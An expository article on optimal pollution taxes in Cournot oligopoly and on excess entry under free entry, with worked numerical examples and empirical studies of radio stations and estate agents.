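# Optimal externality taxes in Cournot oligopoly with free entry

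## Taxing harm when a fixed number of firms compete

An externality is an effect of an activity on people who take no part in it and neither pay nor are paid for it. Dust from a cement kiln is a harmful externality. The kiln's owner pays for limestone and fuel but not for the harm the dust does to neighbours, so the owner has no financial reason to consider that harm when deciding how much cement to make. An externality tax creates one by charging for the harmful activity. How high the tax should be depends on the market in which the firms sell, particularly how many firms there are and whether new ones can enter.

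The standard answer comes from Arthur Cecil Pigou, author of *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). The harm to others from one more unit of an activity is called its marginal damage (d), and a tax per unit equal to d is called a Pigouvian tax. A textbook chapter, CORE Econ's *Unit 10 Market successes and failures*, gives the example of plantations whose crop sells for $400 a ton. A tax of $105 leaves the plantations $295 a ton, so they produce 38,000 tons, the point where one more ton would cost them $295. In a competitive market no single seller can move the price, so each produces until the cost of its last unit, including the tax, equals the price. If the tax equals d, the buyer of that last unit values it at exactly its combined cost to the producer and others.

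Many polluting industries have only a few firms, and each has market power, meaning it can raise the price by selling less. Such a firm limits its output so that the price stays above the cost of another unit, because selling that unit would lower the price of all the others. Some buyers therefore go without, even though they would pay more than a unit costs to make. One reason these industries have few firms is the fixed cost (F), which a firm must pay to operate, however much it produces. A market of a given size can cover that cost for only a limited number of firms.

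The usual model of a market with a few sellers is Cournot competition. Each firm chooses its quantity taking its rivals' quantities as given, and the price then clears the market. In equilibrium, no firm could earn more by changing its own quantity alone. Requate's (2005) survey of the theory, *Environmental Policy under Imperfect Competition*, also covers firms that set prices and firms whose products differ.

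A polluting industry with few firms therefore has two market failures. Firms tend to produce too much when they do not pay for the harm they cause, but market power tends to make them produce too little. A regulator who could correct the market power separately, for instance with an output subsidy, could set the tax equal to marginal damage, d. An environmental agency rarely has that option, so it has to look for the second-best tax, which maximises welfare when another market failure cannot be corrected directly.

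### A running example, and the case of one firm

Suppose buyers will pay a price of p = 100 − Q when firms sell a total of Q units. Every firm has a marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) of c = 10 and a fixed cost of F = 100. Each unit of output causes one unit of emissions, which does harm of d = 30. Welfare is the value of the output to buyers, less production costs, harm and fixed costs. The tax cancels out because the government receives what the firms pay. One more unit costs society 10 in production and 30 in harm, so output should grow until the price falls to 40, at Q = 60.

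James Buchanan (1969) showed that a Pigouvian tax can itself do damage when the polluter is a monopolist. In the example, an untaxed monopolist would sell 45 units, already fewer than the 60 that would be best with all the harm counted, and a tax of 30 would cut its sales to 30. Barnett (1980) derived the rule for the best tax rate, which is below d by an amount that grows with the gap between price and marginal cost and with the output the firm gives up for each unit of emissions it avoids. The rate can be negative, and in the example it is −30, a subsidy of 30 per unit even though each unit does harm of 30, because only a subsidy of that size would induce the monopolist to sell 60. Asch and Seneca showed that whether taxing the full harm is better than no tax depends on how large the harm is relative to the monopolist's margin. The journal note *Effluent taxation in monopoly markets* extended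 their result into a tax formula.

### Several identical firms

Each of n identical firms produces output q, so total output is Q = nq. The tax per unit of emissions is t, which in the example is also the tax per unit of output.

A firm's profit is (p − c − t)q − F. If it sells one more unit it gains p − c − t, but it also lowers the market price slightly, and it loses that fall in price on all q units. Its best quantity is the one at which the gain and the loss are equal:

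p − c − t = −p′(Q) × q

Here p′(Q), a negative number, is the change in price when total output rises by one unit. The left-hand side is the firm's margin (m), the price minus the firm's own marginal cost including the tax. A firm with market power therefore always keeps a positive margin, which is larger the more it sells.

The regulator wants the output at which the last unit is worth its full cost to society:

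p = c + d

Putting c + d in place of p in the definition of the margin gives m = d − t, or

t = d − m

The optimal tax equals marginal damage minus the firms' margin, m. Firms with market power already restrict output as much as competitive firms would under a tax of m, so the regulator only needs to tax the remaining marginal damage.

With five firms, each sells 12 units at the best total output of 60. Because the price falls by 1 for every extra unit sold, each firm's margin is also 12. The best tax is therefore 30 − 12 = 18. The price is then 40, and each firm pays 10 in production costs and 18 in tax on every unit. With a tax of 30, each firm would sell only 10 units, for a total of 50, and the price would be 50.

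The margin in the formula is the one firms earn with the tax in place. Taxed firms sell less and so have less to lose from a fall in price, which narrows their margins. Without a tax, the five firms would each sell 15 units at a margin of 15. A regulator who subtracted that margin from 30 would set the tax at 15, which is too low, and total output would be 62.5.

The best tax changes quickly with the number of firms while that number is small. Total output is 60 and the price is 40 in every row of the table.

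| Number of firms (n) | Best tax (t) | Output per firm (q), equal here to the margin (m) | Profit per firm after fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −30 | 60 | 3,500 |
| 2 | 0 | 30 | 800 |
| 3 | 10 | 20 | 300 |
| 5 | 18 | 12 | 44 |
| 10 | 24 | 6 | −64 |

With two firms, the optimal tax is zero because the duopolists happen to restrict output to the efficient level of 60 on their own. As the number of firms n grows, the margin shrinks towards zero and the optimal tax approaches the Pigouvian level of 30.

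The welfare loss from setting t = d also depends on n. With five firms, welfare is 1,187.5 without a tax, 1,250 with the Pigouvian tax of 30 and 1,300 with a tax of 18, so the Pigouvian tax is too high but still better than no tax. With four firms, having no tax and setting a tax of 30 reduce welfare by the same amount, because output is 12 units too high without the tax and 12 units too low with it. With three or fewer firms, no tax is better than a tax of 30.

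Fixed cost does not enter the formula t = d − m because, with a given number of firms, society pays nF whatever the tax. It does affect the profits in the last column of the table. With five firms, each earns 44 above its costs, which would attract another firm if entry were possible. With ten, each loses 64, and some would have to close. The formula therefore applies to an industry that firms cannot enter or leave. Katsoulacos and Xepapadeas showed in *Environmental Policy Under Oligopoly with Endogenous Market Structure* that the best tax can exceed marginal damage when the number of firms responds to the tax.

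The formula also relies on each unit of output causing one unit of emissions. In Fullerton, Hong and Metcalf's *A Tax on Output of the Polluting Industry Is Not a Tax on Pollution*, the point is that a charge on pollution normally works through two channels. Firms switch to cleaner fuel or install a scrubber, which lowers pollution per unit, and the higher price of the product reduces the number of units sold. The running example has only the fall in sales. For identical firms that can also clean up, the rule becomes

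t = d − m × (dQ/dt) ÷ (dE/dt)

where E is total emissions and the two derivatives are the changes in output and in emissions when the tax rises a little. Their ratio is the output lost for each unit of emissions avoided. If it were one half and the margin were again 12, the best tax would be 24 instead of 18. The easier it is to clean up, the less output the tax destroys, and the closer the best rate lies to d.

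In the running example, a tax of 18 leads firms to produce exactly what a fully informed planner would choose. But when firms choose output and cleanliness separately, one tax rate cannot get both right. Firms that pay less than d for their emissions clean up too little and still sell too little.

### When the firms have different costs

When firms have different costs, Cournot competition also divides production among them inefficiently, and a tax can make this better or worse. Identical firms avoid the problem because it makes no difference which of them produces a given unit. A firm with lower costs sells more than its rival, so it has more to lose from a fall in price. It therefore restrains its output more and keeps a larger margin. Moving one unit of production from the high-cost firm to the low-cost firm would save the difference in cost without affecting buyers, but neither firm has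 a reason to make the move.

Requate (1992), in *Permits or Taxes*, worked out the best tax and the best number of pollution permits for two unequal polluters and found that neither instrument achieves the social optimum. Simpson (1995), in *Optimal Pollution Taxation in a Cournot Duopoly*, found that the best tax need not lie below marginal damage, d, although it does for a monopolist. The tax can exceed d if one firm is sufficiently larger than the other and a higher tax increases the larger firm's cost advantage. The larger firm then expands as the tax rises, and the smaller one contracts. Total output always falls, but the saving from having the lower-cost firm make more of the product can outweigh the loss from having less of it.

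In an example with the same demand, p = 100 − Q, and fixed costs ignored, a clean firm competes with a dirty firm. The clean firm produces at a cost of 10 per unit and emits nothing. The dirty firm produces at a cost of 20 per unit, and each unit does harm of d = 10, so its full cost to society is 30 per unit. When the tax rises by 1, the dirty firm cuts its output by two thirds of a unit. The price rises, and the clean firm produces a third of a unit more.

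At t = d, each firm's margin equals the net value to society of one more unit from that firm, because the firm pays the unit's full cost, including the harm. Raising the tax slightly above d is worthwhile if a third of the clean firm's margin exceeds two thirds of the dirty firm's. With linear demand, the clean firm must therefore sell more than twice as much as the dirty one. At a tax of 10, which equals the marginal damage, the clean firm sells about 36.7 units and the dirty firm about 16.7, so the condition narrowly holds. The best tax is 20, twice the marginal damage, at which the clean firm sells 40 units and the dirty firm 10.

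A difference in production costs is not enough to produce this result. If demand is linear and every unit does the same harm whichever firm makes it, a tax raises both firms' costs equally. Both then cut output by the same amount, so no production moves to the lower-cost firm. The best tax is d minus the average of the two firms' margins, which extends the rule for identical firms. With linear demand, Simpson's exception requires the tax to fall less heavily on the larger firm.

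Simpson expected such cases to be rare. He described his model as almost certainly too simple and specific to apply to any particular policy. He concluded that the Pigouvian rate may be the best rule in practice, because the best tax can be above or below d depending on the assumptions about the market, and regulators have little hope of establishing which assumptions fit a given industry.

The example with the clean and the dirty firm supports Simpson. The best tax is very sensitive to the level of harm. If harm were 7 per unit instead of 10, the best tax would be 2, far below marginal damage rather than far above it, so a regulator who underestimated harm by 30% would adjust the tax in the wrong direction. The gain from adjusting it correctly is also small. Moving from no tax to the Pigouvian tax of 10 raises welfare by about 16.7, and raising the tax further to the best level of 20 adds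 about 5.6, on a total of about 3,050. But in the running example with five identical firms, setting the tax at d loses 50 out of 1,300, and a monopolist's customers can lose much more. Simpson's advice is easier to follow where there are several firms than where there are one or two.

In his model, a tax that burdens a rival more heavily can raise a firm's profit, so a polluting industry need not be united against it. At most one of the two firms can gain from a higher tax, and if one campaigns for an increase, the regulator can infer that the increase would give that firm a relative cost advantage. That advantage is part of the condition for a tax above d, but the firm's support does not show how high the tax should be. Simpson found that a firm which favours higher taxes will usually want them higher than the level that is best for buyers and producers together. In the example, a tax of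 20 maximises welfare, but the clean firm's profit keeps growing until the tax reaches 35 and its rival stops producing.

These results assume that every firm faces the same rate. Long and Soubeyran (2002), in *Selective Penalization Of Polluters*, allowed any number of unequal firms and let the regulator set a separate rate for each. In the simplest version of their model, marginal cost rises with output and a unit of money is worth the same to the government as to anyone else. Each firm's tax then equals the damage it does minus its own margin, which is the rule t = d − m applied firm by firm. Larger firms have larger margins and so pay lower rates. No firm pays more than d per unit of harm, so the tax above d in Simpson's duopoly results from the single rate. The regulator there cannot favour the better firm directly and has to do it by overcharging the other.

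*Emission Taxes and Standards for an Asymmetric Oligopoly* (Long and Soubeyran, 2001), an earlier version of the work, gives the intuition. If the regulator raises the high-cost firm's tax and lowers the low-cost firm's tax so that total output stays the same, the price does not change and the output costs less to produce. If each firm's marginal cost is constant, the regulator can keep shifting output this way, and the best set of taxes leaves only the firm with the lowest social cost (production and harm together) in business.

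That extreme result disappears once public money is scarce. Most taxes discourage work or investment, so raising a dollar of revenue costs the economy more than a dollar. Long and Soubeyran cite estimates of $1.17 to $1.56 for the United States. Favouring the efficient firms then reduces valuable revenue, because they are also the largest taxpayers. With constant marginal costs and equal emissions per unit, the gap between two firms' best tax rates is a fixed multiple of the gap between their social costs. If raising a dollar costs the economy $1.50, the multiple is one half, so a firm whose social cost is 10 higher pays 5 more in tax per unit. If it costs $1.20, the multiple is 2, and the same firm pays 20 more. In both cases the taxes widen the existing cost differences and make the industry more concentrated. The regulator accepts this because, in the model, shifting production to the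 lowest-cost firms lowers the cost of producing any given industry output.

Simpson had ruled out separate rates, arguing that they would be hard to defend politically and would invite sham transactions between firms. Long and Soubeyran accept that openly unequal rates may be unacceptable in most countries, but suggest that uneven inspection and enforcement could have the same effect. Either method would require the regulator to know each firm's costs, and every firm would have a motive to pose as efficient because efficient firms get the lower rates.

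## Why free entry can bring in too many firms

The tax rules so far take the number of firms as given. Under free entry, firms keep entering until one more would make a loss, which leaves profits at about zero. An industry can then have more firms than would maximise welfare, given how firms compete after entry, even though more competitors mean a lower price. Economists call this excess entry.

Free entry can bring in too many firms because an entrant's profit can exceed what it adds to welfare. When a new cement maker opens, some of its sales go to buyers who would otherwise have gone without, and the rest replace sales by existing firms, which is called business stealing. The entrant earns a margin on all its sales, but a buyer who switches supplier gets the same cement as before. The entrant's fixed cost is a real cost to society, because the labour and materials that go into a new kiln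 could have made something else.

Von Weizsäcker (1980), in *A Welfare Analysis of Barriers to Entry*, challenged the belief that easier entry always helps. He built one model with economies of scale and another with goodwill, a form of product differentiation, and found plausible cases in which protecting existing firms more from newcomers would raise welfare. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, supplied the general argument and named the business-stealing effect. They compared free entry with the number of firms chosen by a planner who cannot control what firms do after entry. Suzumura and Kiyono (1987), in *Entry Barriers and Economic Welfare*, found excess entry relative to that benchmark, and also relative to the number chosen by a government that can make firms sell at marginal cost.

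Mankiw and Whinston's theorem applies to firms with the same costs that sell identical products. It assumes that the price stays above marginal cost after entry, and that output per firm falls as firms enter while total output rises. Under these conditions free entry brings in too many firms, with a qualification because the number of firms must be a whole number.

### The gap in the running example

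Suppose the tax stays at 30, equal to marginal damage, so each firm pays the full social cost of a unit, 40. Any remaining conflict between an entrant's interest and society's then comes from market power.

With n firms in the market, each sells 60/(n + 1) units, and its margin per unit is also 60/(n + 1). With five firms, each sells 10 units at a margin of 10 and earns 100, which exactly covers its fixed cost. A sixth firm would reduce each firm's earnings to about 73, so entry stops at five.

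With four firms, each sells 12 units, for a total of 48, at a price of 52. When a fifth firm enters, each sells 10, for a total of 50, at a price of 50. The entrant sells 10 units, but the other four together sell 8 fewer, so buyers get only two more. Those two units are worth about 51 each to buyers and cost society 40 each, including production and the harm they cause. The net gain from them is 22, but the entrant adds a fixed cost of 100, so welfare falls by 78 even though the entrant breaks even.

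The same arithmetic for each successive entrant gives the following table.

| Entrant | Its sales | Sales taken from rivals | Its profit on entry | Change in welfare | Welfare after entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 0 | 800 | +1,250 | 1,250 |
| Second | 20 | 10 | 300 | +150 | 1,400 |
| Third | 15 | 10 | 125 | −12.5 | 1,387.5 |
| Fourth | 12 | 9 | 44 | −59.5 | 1,328 |
| Fifth | 10 | 8 | 0 | −78 | 1,250 |

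Welfare is highest with two firms. A third firm still makes a profit of 125, but it takes two thirds of its sales from its rivals. Once a fifth firm has entered, welfare is the same as under monopoly, because the extra fixed costs cancel the entire gain from the lower price.

Calculus gives the general rule, if n can take fractional values. Let π be profit per firm after the fixed cost. When the tax equals marginal damage, the effect of a little more entry on welfare is

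dW/dn = π + n × m × (dq/dn)

The first term is the entrant's own profit. The second is the loss from business stealing. Each of the n firms changes its output by dq/dn, which is negative, and each unit given up was worth m more to buyers than it cost society. An entrant considers only the first term. Under free entry π is zero, so only the negative second term remains, and welfare would be higher with slightly fewer firms. Mankiw and Whinston also show that profit per firm falls steadily with n, so the best number of firms is below the free-entry number. Firms still make profits at that best number, which a regulator might wrongly take as a sign that the industry needs more competition.

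For the running example, the free-entry number and the best number solve

free entry: (n + 1)² = 3,600/F

best number: (n + 1)³ = 3,600/F

With F = 100, free entry brings in 5 firms, while the best number is about 2.3. The gap can be large because the free-entry number comes from a square root and the best number from a cube root. In Mankiw and Whinston's linear example, free entry brings in seven firms where three would be best, and twenty-six where eight would be.

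Buyers are worse off in the smaller industry. Going from five firms to two raises the price from 50 to 60 and costs buyers 450, while the firms' total profit rises from zero to 600. Welfare rises by 150 only because a dollar of profit counts the same as a dollar saved by a buyer. Suzumura and Kiyono's stronger government would avoid this conflict. In the example, it would keep one firm, make it sell 60 units at a price of 40, and cover its fixed cost with money from elsewhere, for a welfare of 1,700.

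### What the assumptions rule out

If firms took the price as given, price would equal marginal cost and business stealing would do no damage. Each unit an existing firm lost to an entrant would be worth just what it cost to make, so free entry would bring in the right number of firms. But price-taking firms can cover a fixed cost only if their marginal cost rises with output, and in the running example it does not.

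Output per firm usually, but not always, falls when a competitor enters. In a Cournot market with constant marginal cost, it falls if demand curvature (ε = −Qp″/p′, which is zero for linear demand and positive for convex demand) is less than the number of firms. If curvature is greater than the number of firms, existing firms respond to entry by producing more. Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014), in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, show that free entry then brings in too few firms. They also extend the usual result, that free entry brings in too many firms, to industries with limited increasing returns in production, which Mankiw and Whinston's cost assumptions exclude.

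Differences between products weaken the result too, since an entrant that offers something new benefits buyers by more than it can charge them.

The result also holds under other changes to the model, and can even become stronger. Okuno-Fujiwara and Suzumura, in *Symmetric Cournot Oligopoly and Economic Welfare*, let firms invest in cost-cutting research after entering and before choosing their output, and still find excess entry. Bisceglia, Padilla and colleagues (2024), in *On excessive entry in Bayes‐Cournot oligopoly*, study firms that know their own marginal costs but not their rivals'. In their model, a modest entry cost raises both expected output and welfare, and may leave buyers better off. This makes a stronger case for limiting entry than the running example, where limiting entry always hurts buyers.

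### How the gap changes with the fixed cost

As the fixed cost F falls, more firms enter and the gap between the free-entry and optimal numbers of firms widens, but once F is low enough, lowering it further reduces the welfare loss. The next table keeps the tax at 30 and varies F.

| Fixed cost (F) | Firms under free entry | Best whole number of firms | Welfare under free entry | Best welfare | Loss |
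|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2 | 1 | 800 | 950 | 150 |
| 100 | 5 | 2 | 1,250 | 1,400 | 150 |
| 25 | 11 | 4 | 1,512.5 | 1,628 | 115.5 |
| 4 | 29 | 9 | 1,682 | 1,746 | 64 |
| 1 | 59 | 14 | 1,740.5 | 1,778 | 37.5 |

With a fixed cost of 1, 59 firms enter, which is 45 too many, but they spend only 59 in total on fixed costs, so the waste cannot be large. Mankiw and Whinston prove that the loss disappears as the fixed cost approaches zero, provided that the price approaches marginal cost as the number of firms grows. Under free entry, the industry's margins just cover its fixed costs, so as competition drives margins toward zero, total spending on fixed costs must fall too. Excess entry is therefore mainly a problem in industries with high setup costs relative to the size of the market.

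The loss persists if competition never reduces margins. Mankiw and Whinston give the example of a cartel that holds output at the monopoly level however many members it has. In the running example, a cartel would sell 30 units at a price of 70 and earn 900 before fixed costs. With F = 100, nine firms would enter, although one could serve the same buyers, so 800 of fixed costs would be wasted. As F approaches zero, the loss grows to half of the market's maximum surplus of 1,800 before fixed costs.

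### When only a few firms fit

The calculus allows fractional answers, such as 2.3 firms, but real industries have whole numbers of firms. Mankiw and Whinston prove that, with whole numbers and the same assumptions as before, free entry can bring in fewer firms than the best number, but never by more than one.

Suppose that three firms would be best. The third firm must then add value at least equal to its fixed cost, F. This value comes from the increase in total output, which is smaller than one firm's sales because the other two firms cut back. Each extra unit is also worth no more than the price with two firms in the market. The third firm therefore adds less value than each of two firms would earn before fixed costs. Since that value covers F, those earnings do too, and at least two firms will enter.

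One missing firm can matter a great deal when the choice is between none and one, or between one and two, though it hardly matters in an industry of fifty. In the running example, a monopolist earns 900 before its fixed cost F and creates 1,350 of value. The other 450 goes to buyers who would have paid more than the price. If F were 1,000, no firm would enter, and society would forgo a net gain of 350. A second firm, by contrast, would earn 400 before its fixed cost but add only 250 of value, so if F were 300, it would enter and leave society worse off by 50.

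More intense competition can also leave a market with one firm too few. If two firms competed on price instead of quantity, they would drive the price down to 40 and earn nothing towards their fixed costs. A second firm would therefore not enter to compete with the monopolist, although with F = 100 its entry would raise welfare by 350. In Mankiw and Whinston's version of this case, the loss approaches a quarter of the market's potential value as the fixed cost becomes small. They also cite simulations by Perry (1984), which suggest that the restriction to a whole number of firms matters only when free entry produces one or two firms.

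### Radio stations

Radio suits a test of the theorem because a station's costs hardly depend on how many people listen, and a new station can take much of its audience from others. In *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, Berry and Waldfogel (1999) made what they describe as a first attempt to measure the inefficiency. They compared advertising prices, listening and the number of stations across American cities to estimate how audiences and revenue change as stations are added. They then assumed free entry to infer fixed costs. If a city has ten stations, fixed costs must be low enough for ten to cover their costs but too high for an eleventh to do so.

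Compared with the best number of stations, free entry cost stations and advertisers the equivalent of 45% of the industry's revenue. By comparison, the loss of 150 in the running example is 30% of the five firms' combined fixed costs.

Berry and Waldfogel's welfare measure excludes listeners because they pay nothing, so there is no record of what a programme is worth to them. They calculated that the actual number of stations would be optimal if the marginal value of programming to listeners were about three times what advertisers pay for an additional listener. The working-paper version of *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, which covers 135 metropolitan markets, puts the advertisers' price at 4.5 cents per hour. Listeners would therefore have to value an hour at roughly 14 cents, which seems modest. The 45% is best read as the loss to advertisers and stations.

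The 1999 model also treats all stations as equally good substitutes for one another. In *Optimal Product Variety in Radio Markets*, Berry, Eizenberg and Waldfogel (2015) used data from 2001 and allowed stations to differ in quality and in format, such as rock. Applied to the new data, the original model again implied four times as many stations as would be best for stations and advertisers. The richer model implied about twice as many, so assuming interchangeable stations had roughly doubled the estimate. Berry and colleagues also tried several ways of putting a money value on listening, and argued that entry was probably still excessive when the benefit to listeners was counted.

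### Estate agents

American estate agents typically charge a commission of about 6% regardless of the house's price. An agent in an expensive city therefore earns more per sale for roughly the same work, and becoming an agent is easy. In *Can Free Entry Be Inefficient?*, Hsieh and Moretti (2003) studied what happens to the extra money by following 282 metropolitan areas between the 1980 and 1990 censuses, using differences in house prices that came from the price of land. Where land became more expensive, a larger share of workers became estate agents and each agent sold fewer houses per hour worked. The typical agent's real wage did not change because new agents absorbed the whole increase in commissions.

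*The Tragedy of the Commission* (Hsieh 2005), a comment to the US Department of Justice, illustrates excess entry with real estate agents in Boston and Minneapolis. In 1980, houses cost about $100,000 in both cities, and agents sold six a year in Boston and seven in Minneapolis. By 1990, the price in Boston had doubled, and its agents sold 3.3 houses each, compared with 6.6 in Minneapolis. Using Athens, Georgia, as the benchmark for an efficient city, Hsieh estimated the national waste at $8.2 billion in 1990, about half of agents' $16 billion in total earnings.

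This market resembles Mankiw and Whinston's cartel more than a Cournot industry, since the commission rate does not fall when agents enter. Entry adds costs without giving customers a lower price, so the waste is likely to be larger than in an industry where entry does lower the price. The estimate also leaves out any improvement in service. Agents with fewer sales might do more for each client, and Hsieh and Moretti could not fully rule this out. However, they found that buyers spent only slightly longer searching in more expensive cities and that houses there sold faster, so there is little sign that agents did much more work per sale.

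In *The Costs of Free Entry*, Barwick and Pathak (2011) studied service more directly, using records of 257,923 listings and 10,088 agents around Boston from 1998 to 2007. Having more agents in a local market did not make houses more likely to sell or sell faster, but it did reduce experienced agents' market share. Listings by inexperienced agents were 9% less likely to sell than those by agents with six or more years' experience, so entry seems to have lowered average quality.

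Barwick and Pathak estimated that agents gave up other income worth about 80% of their commissions. Some of that work was needed to sell the houses, so their simulation of a commission rate half as high is a better guide to the waste. In the simulation, entry falls by a third and each agent sells 73% more houses. Customers save about $2 billion over the period, but most of that is money that agents would otherwise have received. The gain to society is closer to $900 million, which is the saving in entry costs and in the time of people who do other work instead.

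## The optimal tax when firms can enter and leave

A lower commission rate would reduce wasteful entry by estate agents. A pollution tax can also limit entry, because it reduces what a firm keeps from each sale. But the tax also raises the product's price, so buyers buy less. If total sales fall by the same proportion as the number of firms, the remaining firms are no larger than before and the fixed cost per unit is unchanged.

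### The claim that the tax can exceed marginal damage

In the usual model, the government first announces a tax rate, then firms decide whether to enter, and those that enter choose their output in Cournot competition. The government has only the tax and cannot limit the number of firms or tell them how much to produce. It chooses the rate knowing how many firms would enter at each possible rate. If it set the tax after entry, the number of firms would be fixed and the rule t = d − m would apply again.

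Schoonbeek and de Vries (2008) say in *Environmental Taxes and Industry Monopolization* that Katsoulacos and Xepapadeas use this order of moves. The abstract of *Environmental Policy Under Oligopoly with Endogenous Market Structure* says that the optimal tax "could exceed" marginal damage when the number of firms depends on the tax, contrary to what economists expect under imperfect competition.

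Later accounts disagree about what the two economists found. Long and Soubeyran (1998), in *Pollution, Pigouvian Taxes, and Asymmetric International Oligopoly*, report that the firms in the model are identical, and that the optimal tax is below marginal damage when the number of firms is fixed but could exceed it when firms can enter and have fixed costs. Gautier and Fikru (2024), in *The Design of Emission Taxes in Markets with New Firm Acquisitions*, agree and explain that a higher tax limits excess entry as well as reducing pollution. But Xu and Lee (2018), in *Environmental policies with excess burden of taxation in free-entry mixed markets*, report that the two economists found the optimal tax to be equal to marginal damage.

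Xu and Lee attribute the same finding to Lee (1999), *Optimal Taxation for Polluting Oligopolists with Endogenous Market Structure*. According to that article's abstract, however, the best tax can be below, equal to or above marginal damage, depending on the curvature of demand. It equals marginal damage when demand is linear and emissions are proportional to output. Xu and Lee make both assumptions in their own model, in which a state-owned firm competes with private entrants. If the government sets the tax before entry, the best rate in their model equals marginal damage when public money is not scarce and is lower when it is.

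### The general rule

When the tax rises slightly, some firms leave and the others may change their output.

A firm on the verge of leaving makes no profit, so its revenue just covers its costs and its tax bill. If it closes, society loses the value of its output but no longer bears its costs or the harm from its emissions. The net loss is therefore the tax bill minus the harm, or t − d per unit of emissions, where t is the tax rate and d is marginal damage. This loss is zero when the tax equals marginal damage.

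The output of the firms that stay is different. Buyers value one more unit from such a firm at the price, which exceeds the firm's marginal cost, including the tax, by the margin m. An extra unit of output therefore adds m to welfare, on top of the t − d for each unit of emissions it causes. Adding up these effects gives

dW/dt = (t − d) × (dE/dt) + n × m × (dq/dt)

The first term covers every change in emissions, whether it comes from firms closing or from the others adjusting. The second covers the change in output at the firms that remain. At the best tax rate the two terms add up to zero. Since each firm's margin is m = −p′(Q) × q, as before, the best tax satisfies

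t − d = n × p′(Q) × q × (dq/dt) ÷ (dE/dt)

The slope p′(Q) is negative, and so is dE/dt if a higher tax cuts total emissions. The right-hand side then has the same sign as dq/dt, so the tax should exceed marginal damage only if a higher tax makes each remaining firm produce more.

This is almost the rule for a fixed number of firms, t = d − m × (dQ/dt) ÷ (dE/dt). Free entry replaces dQ/dt, the change in total output, with n × dq/dt, the change in output at surviving firms. Output lost when a firm closes no longer lowers the best tax rate, because closing also saves the firm's fixed cost. When the number of firms is fixed, a tax always reduces output per firm, so the best rate is always below d, but with free entry output per firm can rise or fall.

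The running example shows why. Suppose the tax rises from 30 to 40 in an industry of five firms. Each firm first cuts its output from 10 units to about 8.3 and earns only 69 towards its fixed cost of 100. One firm closes, and the other four take over some of its customers and return to 10 units each. With other demand curves, this expansion may not exactly reverse the initial cut.

### How the shape of demand sets the tax

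From here on, each unit of output causes one unit of emissions and marginal cost is constant, as in the running example. Under free entry, a firm's margin on all its sales just covers its fixed cost, so m × q = F. Substituting m = −p′(Q) × q gives

−p′(Q) × q² = F

Each firm's size therefore depends only on its fixed cost and the steepness of demand. When demand is steep, an extra unit lowers the price a lot, so firms limit their output and keep wide margins. They can then cover the fixed cost with few sales and stay small. Margins are thin when demand is flat, and a firm has to be large to cover its fixed cost.

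A tax reduces total output and so moves the industry to a different point on the demand curve, which may be steeper or flatter. Demand curvature, ε, measures this change: if total output falls by 1%, the curve becomes steeper by ε per cent. Because q is squared in the condition above, each firm's output then falls by ε/2 per cent. Putting this into the general rule gives

t = d − m × ε/2

With a fixed number of firms, the regulator subtracts the whole margin from marginal damage, d, but with free entry, the regulator subtracts ε/2 of it. The best tax therefore equals d if demand is linear (ε = 0) and exceeds d if demand is concave (ε < 0).

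Lee showed that, for general demand and cost functions, the optimal output tax depends on curvature. Gautier and Fikru credit this line of work, which includes Requate's (1997) *Green taxes in oligopoly if the number of firms is endogenous*, with showing that the optimal tax can exceed marginal damage under free entry.

The next table applies the rule to three demand curves. In each market, c = 10, d = 30 and F = 100, and exactly five firms would enter at a tax of 30. For comparison, one column gives the best tax with the number of firms fixed at five. The number of firms can be fractional.

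| Demand | Curvature (ε) | Rule under free entry | Best tax with five firms fixed | Best tax with free entry | Firms at that tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concave: p = 75 − Q²/100 | −1 | d + m/2 | 16.0 | 34.8 | 4.3 |
| Linear: p = 100 − Q | 0 | d | 18.0 | 30.0 | 5.0 |
| Convex: p = 471.4/√Q (price elasticity 2) | 1.5 | d − 0.75m | 26.0 | 27.0 | 5.2 |

Free entry raises the best tax in all three markets, but it lifts the rate above marginal damage only where demand is concave.

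Demand is concave when many buyers would pay close to the same top price, perhaps because they could all switch to the same substitute. The demand curve is then nearly flat at low output. A tax that reduces output moves the industry towards this flatter part, where margins are thinner and each firm must produce more to cover its fixed costs. In the first market, raising the tax from 30 to 34.8 increases each firm's output from 10 units to about 10.5, so the industry spends less on fixed costs for each unit it sells. The effect is larger when demand is more strongly curved. If the price fell with the cube of output instead of the square, the optimal tax would be d + m.

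Demand is convex when a few buyers would pay far more than the rest. As the price rises, only these buyers remain. They are less sensitive to the price, so firms can keep wider margins and survive on fewer sales. Raising the tax then makes excess entry worse even though some firms leave, because each remaining firm spreads its fixed cost over less output. In the third market, lowering the tax from 30 to 27 attracts slightly more firms but increases output per firm from 22.5 units to about 25.4.

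The gap between the best tax and d also depends on fixed costs. Under free entry the margin equals the fixed cost per unit, F/q, so the gap is ε/2 times that cost. An industry with low fixed costs per unit should therefore have a tax close to d, whatever the shape of demand. If fixed costs per unit are 20% of the price and curvature is −1, as in the first market, the tax should exceed d by 10% of the price.

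Even where the gap is sizeable, setting the best tax rate raises welfare only slightly. In the concave market, welfare rises from about 833 at a tax of 30 to 844 at the best rate. In the convex market, it rises from 5,000 to about 5,032. To achieve these gains of around 1%, the regulator has to know how the slope of demand changes, which is harder to estimate than the slope itself.

We can also use prices to tell whether firms have grown. With free entry, the price minus the tax equals c + F/q, the average cost of a unit before tax. If a tax increase of 1 eventually raises the price by less than 1, average cost must have fallen, so each firm is producing more. With five firms, the price would rise by about 0.91 in the concave market, exactly 1 in the linear one and about 1.18 in the convex one.

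The comparison is valid only after firms have had time to enter and leave. While the number of firms stays at five, a tax increase of 1 raises the price by only five sixths, even if demand is linear. A regulator who measured the price too soon would wrongly conclude that the tax should exceed marginal damage.

### Why fewer firms are not enough

The running example, with its linear demand, shows that one argument for setting the tax above marginal damage is incomplete. The argument is that free entry brings in too many firms and a higher tax removes some of them. Gautier and Fikru summarise the older literature in much this way.

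| Tax | Firms | Output per firm | Total output | Price | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 10 | 80 | 20 | 800 |
| 10 | 7 | 10 | 70 | 30 | 1,050 |
| 20 | 6 | 10 | 60 | 40 | 1,200 |
| 30 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 1,250 |
| 40 | 4 | 10 | 40 | 60 | 1,200 |
| 50 | 3 | 10 | 30 | 70 | 1,050 |

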